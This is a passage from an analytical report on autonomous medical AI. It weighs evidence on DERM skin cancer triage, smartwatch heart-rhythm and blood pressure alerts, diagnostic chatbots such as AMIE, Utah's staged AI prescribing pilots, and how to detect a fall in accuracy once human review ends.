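The company's data can also help a hospital decide whether to use DERM alone. DERM classified 217 confirmed cancers as benign, so second readers presumably ordered most of the biopsies that revealed them. They therefore found about one cancer for every 200 lesions they checked, and one melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma for every 420. The imaginary health service in the earlier examples would accept 2,000 readings to find one more cancer, so it would keep the second read. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read by its own dermatologists, or £3,400 per cancer found.

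The readings are only part of the burden, because second readers also refer people who don't have cancer. They declined to discharge 40% of the cases that an earlier version of DERM had judged non-malignant at a Birmingham hospital, and 50% in West Suffolk. None of the lesions from these cases that were later biopsied was malignant. At those rates, finding one missed cancer would take 80 to 100 extra referrals, whereas the urgent pathway overall makes about 16 for each confirmed cancer. In addition, half of the missed cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which usually do little harm if treatment starts a few months late.

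The second read is therefore worth keeping if the readers refer few patients. If they refer half of the cases, they use up appointments at which clinicians would find more cancer in other patients.

NHS England suggests that hospitals start with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". It doesn't say how many cases they should check to gain that confidence. If one in 200 lesions cleared by the AI is cancer, a hospital that checks 200 of them has a 37% chance of finding no cancers (0.995^200). Its staff could then become confident with little evidence of how often the AI misses cancer.

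### Darker skin and rare cancers

One of the studies that Walton and colleagues reviewed included 159 lesions on skin of types 5 and 6, the two darkest on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Of the 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, one was an invasive cancer. DERM correctly referred it and two pre-cancers, but one cancer is too few to estimate DERM's sensitivity on dark skin. DERM recognised only 44% of the benign lesions, compared with about 72% in the Birmingham and London data, so people with dark skin may have more false alarms.

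Skin Analytics says in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* that there is no evidence that DERM does worse in black or brown skin. It says data are lacking because only 0.5% of UK skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients. But it also says DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers. If 0.5% of those were in Black and Asian patients, its records would contain about 125 such cases, although not all would be in skin of types 5 and 6. That might be enough for a useful first estimate of how well DERM performs in darker skin.

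DERM's studies also often excluded lesions on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where a larger share of melanomas grow in people with dark skin. Even a good result in dark skin would be weak evidence that DERM can detect these melanomas.

Evidence on rare skin cancers is just as limited. There are about 45 types besides the three common ones, including Merkel cell carcinoma, which is more aggressive than melanoma. DERM has no class for any of them. If it labels a Merkel cell tumour as another cancer, the patient still sees a specialist, but if it labels the tumour as a harmless growth of blood vessels, the patient is discharged. In the largest study that Walton and colleagues reviewed, only about 17 of 8,571 lesions were rare cancers, too few to show how often either happens.

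### DERM Zero

Skin Analytics (2026) launched DERM Zero in June. The company says the tool "definitively" marks harmless lesions as harmless without a clinician's review and flags the others for medical assessment. DERM Zero has Class III certification and works with an ordinary smartphone, without a dermoscope. The company intends it for general practices, pharmacies and community settings.

The announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for DERM Zero. The patients, cancers and years of use it cites all come from DERM. NICE's recommendation doesn't cover the new product, because NICE assessed DERM's use on dermoscopic photographs of patients a GP had already referred.

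The camera is the most obvious difference. Without a dermoscope, photographs don't give the software a magnified view beneath the skin's surface, and their lighting and distance vary more. In one DERM study, accuracy differed between three phones even though the photographs were taken through a dermoscope.

A GP and a pharmacy customer also choose lesions differently. Before referring a patient, a GP has usually asked how the mole has changed and compared its size, shape and colour with a checklist. A pharmacy customer may point to the mole that bothers her most and miss a dangerous one on her back that she can't see.

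Skin cancer will be less common among pharmacy customers than among hospital patients. The table shows expected results for 10,000 people, based on DERM's sensitivity and specificity in Birmingham and London and on assumed skin cancer rates of 6% for hospital patients and 0.5% for pharmacy customers. The last column shows what would happen if the simpler camera reduced sensitivity to 80%.

| Result | Hospital | Pharmacy | Pharmacy, 80% sensitivity |
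|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 577 | 48 | 40 |
| Cancers wrongly cleared | 23 | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | 3,252 | 3,443 | 3,443 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 6 | 72 | 86 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.6% | 99.97% | 99.8% |

The pharmacy would send about a third of its customers to a doctor, and almost none of them would have cancer. With the worse camera it would miss one cancer in five, but its negative predictive value would still be higher than the hospital's.

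Finally, nobody might check the rest of the patient's skin. A dermatologist who sees a patient can examine the whole body and sometimes finds a cancer the patient hadn't noticed. Clinical experts told NICE that dermatologists are currently too busy for this to be practical, so DERM's hospital patients may not lose much. But a GP can at least glance at the other moles on the same arm, which a phone photo of a single mole doesn't show.

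Whether DERM Zero helps therefore depends on who uses it. It could lead to early treatment for someone who would never have shown the mole to a doctor, but someone who was about to book an appointment may decide not to after a clear result, so the AI replaces a GP's examination. The company could measure both effects by testing DERM Zero in pharmacies and having a dermatologist examine everyone, including the people it clears. Until the company publishes such a study, a pharmacy could reasonably use DERM Zero to persuade reluctant customers to see a doctor, but shouldn't use it to tell worried customers that they don't need to.

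## Wearables and consumer tests for people without symptoms

A smartwatch tests people who have not noticed any problem, unlike pharmacy customers who ask about a mole, and it can go on testing them for years. If it detects a possible heart problem, it alerts the wearer directly. The alert is an autonomous referral because no clinician checks it first.

A person without symptoms benefits from an alert from a wearable or consumer test only if treating the disease now works better than treating it once symptoms appear. Diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis largely meet this condition. The evidence that earlier treatment works better is much weaker for some of the diseases that consumer products screen for.

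### Overdiagnosis and false positives

A person who is overdiagnosed has the disease, unlike someone with a false positive, but it would never have caused symptoms or death even if nobody had found it. The disease might never progress, or the person might die of something else first. A slow-growing prostate cancer could therefore be an overdiagnosis in a man of 85 but dangerous to a man of 55.

A confirmatory test can correct a false positive but not an overdiagnosis. If a scan flags a cancer that would never have grown, a biopsy will still show cancer and the patient will get treatment. He will probably believe that the scan saved his life. Neither he nor his doctor can find out otherwise, because once the cancer is treated they can't see what it would have done.

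More accurate software should raise fewer false alarms, but it may increase overdiagnosis if it also finds smaller and slower-progressing disease.

Survival figures can improve even when early detection has no benefit. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 regardless of treatment. He survives three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the cancer at 67, but eight years if a scan finds it at 62. Scanning men like him would raise their five-year survival from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life. To learn whether early detection helps, researchers have to randomly assign people to testing or no testing, then count strokes or deaths instead of diagnoses.

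### Irregular pulse alerts

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm in which blood can pool in the heart and form clots, which cause a stroke if they travel to the brain. According to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2022 *Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, about 20% of people who have a stroke linked to the condition are first diagnosed with it at the time of the stroke or soon afterwards. Anticoagulants are drugs that prevent clots. In five trials of people with clinically diagnosed atrial fibrillation, the anticoagulant warfarin cut the rate of strokes caused by clots by about two-thirds. Anticoagulants can also cause serious bleeding.

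The watch shines light into the skin and measures changes in blood volume, which show the time between heartbeats. Apple's software checks the pulse for a minute at a time. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* explains that the software alerts the wearer if at least five of six consecutive readings within 48 hours are irregular. Fitbit's rule requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. Either alert means only that the pulse looks irregular. Confirming atrial fibrillation takes an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity.

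In the Apple-funded study *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) tested Apple's alerts. Anyone who received an alert could consult a doctor remotely, and the doctor might then send them an ECG patch to wear for a week.

| Stage of the Apple Heart Study | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 |
| Received an alert | 2,161 |
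| Began a remote consultation | 945 |
| Received an ECG patch | 658 |
| Returned the patch | 450 |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | about 153 |

Only a fifth of the people who received an alert returned a patch, and 34% of those who did had atrial fibrillation. The alert was therefore right for 7% of the people who received it if nobody else had the condition, and for 86% if everyone else did. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing patches leave the true figure very uncertain.

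Atrial fibrillation can also come and go, so a patch worn for a week may miss it. When the watch issued another alert while someone was wearing the patch, the patch's ECG showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. The software therefore seems good at recognising the rhythm when it occurs.

It is less clear how many cases the alert misses. According to MedTech Dive, among people who answered the final survey, 404 of the 929 with an alert and 3,070 of the 293,015 without one reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. By those answers, the alert caught only 12% of new cases, but many of the answers were probably mistaken. The participants' average age was 41, and the Task Force puts the prevalence below 0.2% in people under 55, so a rate of new diagnoses above 1% in a few months is hard to believe. Perez and colleagues did not design the study to measure sensitivity.

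Some people clearly benefited from prompt attention. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the researchers urgently contacted 20 participants, about one in 21,000 of those enrolled. Of these, 18 had atrial fibrillation with a heart rate above 200 beats a minute.

Alerts can also make people anxious. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* describes interviews with 76 people who had been warned of an irregular heartbeat, mostly by a blood pressure monitor. A third reported mild anxiety and 8% reported moderate anxiety. *An Apple (Watch) a Day*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, recounts a 2020 case in which repeated alerts led a patient to make many needless visits to emergency rooms and clinics.

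### The LOOP trial

LOOP, a Danish randomised trial, tested whether finding more atrial fibrillation prevents strokes (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021, *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*). The researchers enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke, usually high blood pressure. They assigned a quarter of them to have a small heart monitor implanted under the skin and the rest to usual care. If the monitor recorded an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more, the researchers recommended anticoagulants. They followed most participants for more than five years.

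| Outcome | Implanted monitor (1,501 people) | Usual care (4,503 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Anticoagulants started | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Death from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% |

The monitor detected atrial fibrillation in 477 people, compared with about 183 expected in a usual-care group of the same size. The other 294 (62% of those diagnosed) would not have been diagnosed during the trial without it. This is an upper limit on overdiagnosis, since some of them would later have been diagnosed or had a stroke.

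By the same comparison, the monitored group had about 17 fewer strokes or clots than expected and 13 more major bleeds. Both differences could be due to chance. For strokes and clots, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase. The headline of the European Society of Cardiology's *Continuous heart rhythm monitoring and treatment if indicated does not prevent stroke* (2021) is too strong, because the trial didn't rule out a benefit. Svendsen and colleagues planned for a 35% reduction, so they enrolled too few people to detect a smaller one reliably. If the observed difference is real, monitoring 62 people for six years prevents one stroke or clot.

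The most likely explanation for the weak result is that brief atrial fibrillation is less dangerous than the kind doctors usually diagnose. Svendsen and colleagues cite a registry study in which stroke risk rose significantly only with episodes longer than about 23.5 hours. Most cases that screening finds involve much shorter episodes. In mSToPS, an American trial that used ECG patches, only 13% of people with newly detected atrial fibrillation had an episode longer than 24 hours.

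LOOP's results are hard to apply directly to watches. A watch that needs several irregular readings will miss many of the short episodes that an implant records, so a larger share of what it finds may be worth treating. But LOOP's participants were much more likely to have a stroke than the average watch owner. Suppose anticoagulants prevent two-thirds of strokes and cause five major bleeds a year per 1,000 patients. They would then prevent 20 strokes a year per 1,000 patients with a 3% yearly risk of stroke, but only two per 1,000 patients with a 0.3% risk, for whom the bleeding may well outweigh the benefit.

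The Task Force, an independent panel that assesses preventive care in the US, found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults over 50 without symptoms for atrial fibrillation. It found no trials that compared consumer devices with no screening. The largest trial it reviewed, Sweden's STROKESTOP, invited people aged 75 or 76 to record their heart rhythm with a handheld ECG for two weeks. After almost seven years, the invited group had 8% fewer strokes caused by clots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The combined rate of strokes, clots, serious bleeding and deaths was 4% lower in that group. This difference was barely significant, and the researchers had adopted the combined measure partway through the trial.

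The Task Force says its position isn't advice against screening. A 75-year-old with high blood pressure has good reason to show a doctor an alert from a watch, but the evidence doesn't support telling healthy 40-year-olds that the watch will protect them from a stroke.

### Blood pressure alerts

In September 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for hypertension, or high blood pressure. The software analyses data from the watch's light sensor over 30-day periods. Apple trained it first on unlabelled sensor data from more than 86,000 people, then on data from about 9,800 who had also measured their blood pressure at home. According to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025), the feature doesn't measure blood pressure directly. It can alert the wearer but shows no blood pressure reading.

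Apple tested its hypertension alert feature on 1,863 people with no previous diagnosis of hypertension. The feature's sensitivity was 41.2% and its specificity 92.3%. About 31% of participants had hypertension, so 71% of alerts were correct. The feature caught 53.7% of cases of more severe (stage 2) hypertension.

*Ethical Challenges With Smartwatch-Based Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* cites a 1.4% prevalence of undiagnosed atrial fibrillation in people over 65. At that prevalence, 93% of the alerts from a test this accurate would be false. A smaller share of the blood pressure alerts are false because hypertension is so common.

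The likelihood that an alert is correct still varies with age. If 10% of a younger group and 45% of an older group have undiagnosed hypertension, and the feature is equally accurate in both, an alert is more likely to be correct in the older group.

| Result per 1,000 people | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 41 | 185 |
| Needless alerts | 69 | 42 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 37% | 81% |
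| People with hypertension and no alert | 59 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 7% | 34% |

If everyone with an alert saw a doctor, the younger group would make 69 needless visits to find 41 cases, and the older group would make 42 needless visits to find 185. An alert is therefore much more reliable in the older group, but the absence of one is much less reliable there.

The FDA's summary shows that the feature's specificity was 1.09 times as high in people under 60 as in older people, but its sensitivity was lower in the younger group. If the specificity were 94% in the younger group and 86% in the older, the older group would have more false alerts (77 against 54), but a far larger share of its alerts would still be correct.

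Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. In a two-year study, six 30-day checks wrongly flagged about 14% of healthy people at least once, and most of them had their first alert in the first month. If each check had wrongly flagged 7.7% of healthy people at random, the total would have been 38%. The software seems to make the same mistakes about the same people, so a wearer shouldn't take a second alert as independent confirmation of the first.

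A false hypertension alert from a smartwatch need not do much harm. According to *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, the alert encourages people to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor. An arm cuff is cheap and painless, and a week of normal readings would prevent many needless appointments.

The outcome condition is also easier to meet than for atrial fibrillation, because doctors have long known that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks. However, the studies behind the FDA's clearance measured accuracy, not whether the alerts themselves improve anyone's health. The alerts could also lead to overdiagnosis, because Apple's study counted anyone at or above 130/80 as having hypertension, and many people just over that line would never be harmed by their blood pressure.

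### When the watch gives no alert

The FDA warns in its summary that the absence of an alert "does not indicate the absence of hypertension". The Japanese regulator, PMDA, reports that 331 of the 1,516 people in Apple's study who received no alert had hypertension, or 22%, compared with 31% of everyone with a result. The absence of an alert therefore lowered the chance of hypertension by only nine percentage points.

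A wearer, however, may take months without a warning to mean that his blood pressure is normal. The feature also gives no warning if it hasn't collected enough data, as happened to 83 people in the same study, or if the watch hasn't been worn at all.

False reassurance does damage only if it changes what people do. Let m be the share of people with hypertension who would have had their blood pressure measured this year without the watch. Assume that everyone with an alert follows it up. The watch's gains and losses are then equal if the share of people without an alert who skip that measurement is

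(1 − m) ÷ m × 0.412 ÷ 0.588

If half would have had a measurement anyway, the watch would do more harm than good only if more than 70% of those without an alert skipped theirs, which seems unlikely. If 80% would have had one, that threshold falls to 18%. The alerts are therefore most useful to people who rarely see a doctor and could make things worse for people who already have regular checks.

Apple could reduce the danger by telling wearers each month whether the watch collected enough data, and that the feature misses more than half of cases. It could also remind wearers who get no alert to have an ordinary blood pressure test.

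### Whole-body scans

Some companies sell whole-body scans to healthy people and use AI to help read the images. If a radiologist examines the images before the customer gets the report, the AI isn't autonomous. Overdiagnosis remains a problem even when a clinician checks the AI's reading.

Suppose a scan shows a small lump in the kidney of a man without symptoms. Another scan might not settle what it is, so he has a biopsy, which can cause bleeding. If the lump is harmless, he has had an invasive test because of a false alarm. If it is a cancer that would never have grown, he may lose part of the kidney without benefit. If it is a dangerous cancer that doctors can cure only at this stage, the scan saves his life. If the cancer has already spread, he may die at the same age as he would have without the scan.

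The balance of benefit and harm depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose 1,000 people buy a scan, which finds harmless lumps in 150 and cancers in 10. A second scan clears 120 of the people with harmless lumps, and the other 30 have biopsies, as do the 10 with cancer. Five of the cancers would never have caused trouble, three would have ended the same way whenever doctors found them, and two can be cured only if they are treated now. The scans lead to 40 biopsies and ten courses of cancer treatment, and help two people. These figures are invented, and the true balance could be better or worse.

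Better software might flag 50 harmless lumps instead of 150. If a second scan cleared the same proportion of them, 20 people would need biopsies instead of 40. The five people with harmless cancers would still have treatment they didn't need.

Like a chest X-ray, a whole-body scan checks for many conditions at once, so false alarms add up even if the rate for each condition is low. Confirming a finding often takes a needle biopsy or an operation, whereas confirming the blood pressure alert takes an arm cuff. A company can't tell a customer how likely the scan is to help him unless a randomised trial has measured health outcomes.

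### Which products are worth using

There is a good case for some consumer tests. They can cost little, reach people who never attend a clinic, and begin with a harmless step. Adults may also want to learn about their health even if the benefit is uncertain.

Reach is the most impressive of these advantages. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion smartwatches have pulse sensors, and Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* reports plans to offer the blood pressure feature in more than 150 countries. But watches don't necessarily reach the people at greatest risk. In the Apple Heart Study, irregular pulse alerts went to 0.16% of participants under 40 and more than 3% of those over 65, according to MobiHealthNews' *Apple Heart Study results*. The average participant was much closer in age to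 the younger group.

The software may add almost nothing to the price of a watch, but people other than the buyer pay for part of the follow-up. If half a billion people wore these watches, 2.6 million would get irregular pulse alerts at the Apple Heart Study's rate of 0.52%. If most of them wanted an ECG, patients with symptoms might have to wait longer for theirs.

The argument from personal choice is strongest when buyers know what a test might lead to. Someone can reasonably decide to wear a watch that might prompt a week of blood pressure readings. Making an informed choice about a whole-body scan is much harder, because buyers need to consider the chance of a biopsy or an operation that does no good. They may also find it very hard to leave a lump alone once they know about it.

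The case for consumer tests applies well to the blood pressure alert, provided that people who get no alert keep having ordinary checks. The alert screens for one common condition, a cheap test can confirm the result, and effective treatment exists. No single test can confirm the answers of a chatbot that takes questions about any symptom.

The first step after an irregular pulse alert, an ECG, is harmless, but the next may be years of treatment with a drug that can cause bleeding, and trials haven't clearly shown that earlier detection prevents strokes. The alert makes most sense for older people with other risk factors. Apple and Fitbit could turn it off by default for young people without them, but would then miss the rare person whose heart is racing dangerously.

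Whole-body scans cost more than smartphone mole checks and reach fewer people. The scan itself may be harmless, but the follow-up often causes harm. Smartphone mole checks are cheap and can reach many people, but wrongly telling someone that a mole is harmless can be dangerous.

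## Conversational AI and the need for a bounded task

Unlike a smartwatch wearer, a chatbot user can ask about a headache, a rash and an uncle's heart attack in the same message. The chatbot may answer well, but it is much harder to find out in advance how often it will answer badly.

Diagnosis without clinician review needs a bounded task, which is one that meets four conditions. The developer knows what inputs the system will receive, the system chooses from a fixed set of answers, a reference standard shows whether each answer was right, and a rule determines which cases the system refuses.

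| Limit | Diabetic eye test | Open conversation about health |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | Photographs of each eye from a specified camera | Whatever the user types, with anything left out |
| Fixed answers | More than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or no result | Any diagnosis, several at once, or general advice |
| Reference standard | A reading centre's grade and retinal scans | Often just a doctor's later opinion |
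| Rule for refusing cases | Reject poor photographs and exclude people with symptoms or known retinopathy | Hard to apply until the conversation has revealed the problem |

Because of these limits, a trial can predict what will happen to the next patient. The next person to take the eye test will have the same kind of photographs as the 819 people in the IDx-DR trial and get one of the same possible results, whereas the next person to use a chatbot may raise a problem that nobody raised in its trial.

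Some tasks meet the condition only in part. Software that clears chest X-rays has known inputs, but a "normal" result must rule out dozens of diseases. A conversation can also be bounded. A chatbot that asked ten fixed questions about a cough, then either ordered a sputum test or passed the person to a nurse, would meet the condition about as well as the eye test does.

### A diagnostic chatbot in a Boston clinic

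Google's AMIE is a language-model system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it on 100 adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment and received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who also got the transcript.

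A physician watched every conversation between AMIE and a patient live through a shared screen. The physician could stop the conversation if there was a risk of harm, if AMIE distressed the patient, or if the patient asked, and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but spoke up three times, to check for a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would affect many people if the AI were a public chatbot.

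Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments. AMIE listed the final diagnosis first for 56% of the other 98, in its top three for 75%, and in its top seven for 90%. A list of seven can help a clinician prepare, but a patient with no clinician has to act on the list alone. AMIE's first suggestion was wrong for 44% of patients, although some wrong diagnoses would lead to the same next step as the right one.

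The reference standard was also weaker than the eye test's. Three doctors read each patient's records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. A test had confirmed the diagnosis for 46 patients, but for the other 52 it rested on a clinician's judgment, and the clinic had sent AMIE's list to the clinicians beforehand. If the list influenced a clinician, AMIE was scored against its own suggestion. AMIE scored somewhat higher on these 52 patients, but their illnesses may have been easier to recognise. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary.

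The comparison with clinicians has the same problem, because the clinicians usually had AMIE's interview when they met the patient. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with clinicians plus AMIE. Evaluators who didn't know whose work they were judging gave similar ratings to AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

Brodeur and colleagues had already bounded the task considerably. Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, and the study included only English speakers with a single complaint and a computer. It excluded pregnancy and mental health. Even so, two of the 114 people who started a conversation wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records. One raised a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem, so both had to leave the study. Patients can take a conversation outside its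 intended task in a way they can't with an eye test.

### Worried, healthy users

Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, works through a case step by step and chooses which tests to order. In a peer-reviewed study, it was more accurate than generalist physicians on two sets of cases and chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The study used simulations instead of consultations with real patients.

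A simulated patient supplies a finding when the software asks for it, but a real patient may forget a medicine, describe a heart attack as indigestion or refuse a blood test. Sets of diagnostic cases also usually cover only people who have something to diagnose. High accuracy on them therefore mostly measures sensitivity, the ability to find disease when it is present, and doesn't show what the system would tell people who are well.

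Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about their headaches, and ten of them have a brain tumour. The chatbot gives everyone seven possible causes. If "brain tumour" is on all ten patients' lists, the chatbot scores 100% on the tumour cases. But it might also be on the lists of 3,000 people without a tumour, many of whom will want a scan. A study that included only tumour cases would miss those 3,000 false alarms. A longer list can only raise this kind of accuracy, as it did for AMIE, but it also gives healthy people more diseases to worry about.

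A worried person can ask a conversational AI the same question every night, adding details until the answer changes. Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's misleading reasoning could lead language models away from the correct diagnosis, and an anxious user's theory might do the same. The physicians who supervised AMIE mentioned, as a hypothetical concern, the risk of validating health anxiety too readily. Measuring that risk would take a trial that enrols healthy users and counts the appointments, scans and repeat conversations that follow.

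### Urgent cases judged too mild

The opposite error is to tell someone with an emergency that it can wait. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to rest at home has ruled out an emergency without clinician review. Brodeur and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that chatbots without human oversight may underestimate how urgent a case is, and that patients can't always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate. Their own study couldn't measure this error well, because staff had screened out emergencies first.

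Overall accuracy can hide such errors. If 50 of 10,000 users need emergency care, a chatbot that recognises 40 of them and needlessly sends 5% of the others to hospital is right 95% of the time, but it leaves ten people at home with an emergency. A more cautious chatbot might recognise 48 emergencies but send 20% of the others to hospital, which adds about 190 needless visits for each extra emergency it catches.

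The best argument for letting chatbots talk freely is that people already use them. Almost a quarter of the patients in the AMIE study had asked a chatbot about their own health, and for many people the alternative at midnight is a search engine. The bounded-task condition restricts diagnosis and clearance but allows general explanation. A chatbot could explain a condition, send people with danger signs to hospital, and refer everyone else who wants a diagnosis to a clinician, though these referrals would create more appointments. Another option is fast review. Brodeur and colleagues mention that a physician must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, within 15 minutes.

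### Utah's three-stage pilots

Utah can suspend some of its rules, usually for 12 months, for a company that wants to test AI. It has used this power to let AI systems renew or issue prescriptions while physicians gradually reduce their review. These pilots concern treatment, so even excellent results wouldn't show that AI can safely diagnose alone. But withdrawing review in stages could work for diagnosis.

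Doctronic's pilot, which Utah announced in January 2026, renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. The patient talks to an AI, but the task is bounded. The patient photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks pharmacy records and can approve the renewal, refuse it or pass the case to a physician. It can't change a dose or start a new medicine. A later pilot by the company Legion does the same for psychiatric medicines, and sends patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

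In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI writes first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The patient scans their face with a phone, and the software grades the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels (TechSpot, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*, 2026). In the first stage, two Utah-licensed physicians review every prescription (Cybernews, *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*).

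| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

The pilots differ in how clearly they define success. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in the first stage and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Digital Trends reports Nolla's claim that clinicians approve over 97% of its AI's prescriptions and make only minor adjustments to the rest. That approval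 rate might not be enough to pass Legion's first stage.

### The physicians' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot because they feared the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This review answers the objection only for the first stage. The state promised that the company would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the later stages, but did not say what result would count.

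After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

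The board had also complained that nobody consulted it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah has since dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Two other new pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has also recruited outside evaluators. These changes mostly settle the complaint about consultation, but they won't satisfy John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, who says AI that practises medicine alone must meet the same high standards as humans and doubts that it can.

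### When to move to the next stage, and when to go back

Agreement with physicians is a poor test on its own. If one renewal request in 200 were unsafe, software that approved every request would agree with careful physicians 99.5% of the time and pass both of Legion's stages. The first stage of a diagnostic programme should therefore count missed disease and false alarms separately. Clinicians in that stage should also record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, to limit automation bias.

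A stage should also continue until it has included a set number of patients with the disease, however many people that takes. Among 250 women at breast screening, only about two would have cancer.

Reviewing results afterwards protects patients only if the clinic can reach them in time. Nolla's weekly review suits acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A week's delay would also do little harm to most people with diabetic eye disease. A weekly review would be useless for stroke, so software that detects strokes could not safely use this stage.

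For a diagnostic system, the programme could write down rules like these before it starts:

| Change | What should permit it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| From review before the result to review afterwards | The AI misses no more disease than the agreed limit, judged against confirmed diagnoses, and refuses the cases it should | Missed disease rises above the limit, or the clinic can't reach wrongly cleared patients in time |
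| From review of every result to review of a sample | Accuracy holds up in daily use, referred patients get care, and late review rarely changes a result that matters | The share of positive results shifts without explanation, or staff stop doing the checks |

Full review should resume at once, and the investigation should follow. Utah can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify any result that would restore full review. Officials would have to make that decision under pressure from a company that wants to continue the pilot and patients who like the service.

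A single missed case shouldn't always trigger a reversal, because the limit has to allow for the errors the programme accepted when it started. But the limit shouldn't allow for some errors, such as clearing a patient whose image the software should have rejected.

A system should also return to the first stage after a software change, unless tests show that the change doesn't affect its results. This rule is burdensome for language models. Halfway through the AMIE study, after 50 conversations, the researchers switched to a faster model because the original responded too slowly. They expected minimal loss of performance, and relying on that expectation was reasonable because a physician was watching every conversation. Without a physician watching, the first 50 conversations would have been weak evidence about the safety of the next 50.

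## Detecting errors when nobody reads the images

Rules for restoring full review are useful only if someone notices that the AI has got worse. While clinicians read every image, their readings provide a check on the software. If a radiologist recalls a woman whose mammogram the software rated normal, the disagreement is recorded, and a biopsy may show which was right. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, a paper on software that looks for bleeding in the brain, notes that hospitals currently monitor radiology AI by comparing its output with radiologists' labels, which are treated as the correct answers. A hospital that ends these readings to save work will no longer have new labels for that comparison.

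False alarms remain fairly easy to notice because the people the AI refers still see a clinician. Missed disease is harder to notice, since a hospital may hear of a missed case only if the patient comes back, as with the skin patients DERM discharges. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes present monitoring as mostly manual and reactive, relying on audits of past cases, reports of harm and informal feedback from users. That feedback is lost if nobody reads the images.

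### Why accuracy falls after approval

Software can stay the same for years while the machines and patients around it change.

A change of machine can be enough to make an autonomous AI unsafe. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, the AI flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines, but only 4 of 82 on the other two makes. A separate threshold for Philips reduced the 12 misses to 8. The AI was certified in Europe and licensed for all three makes, and the programme hadn't known that its performance differed between them.

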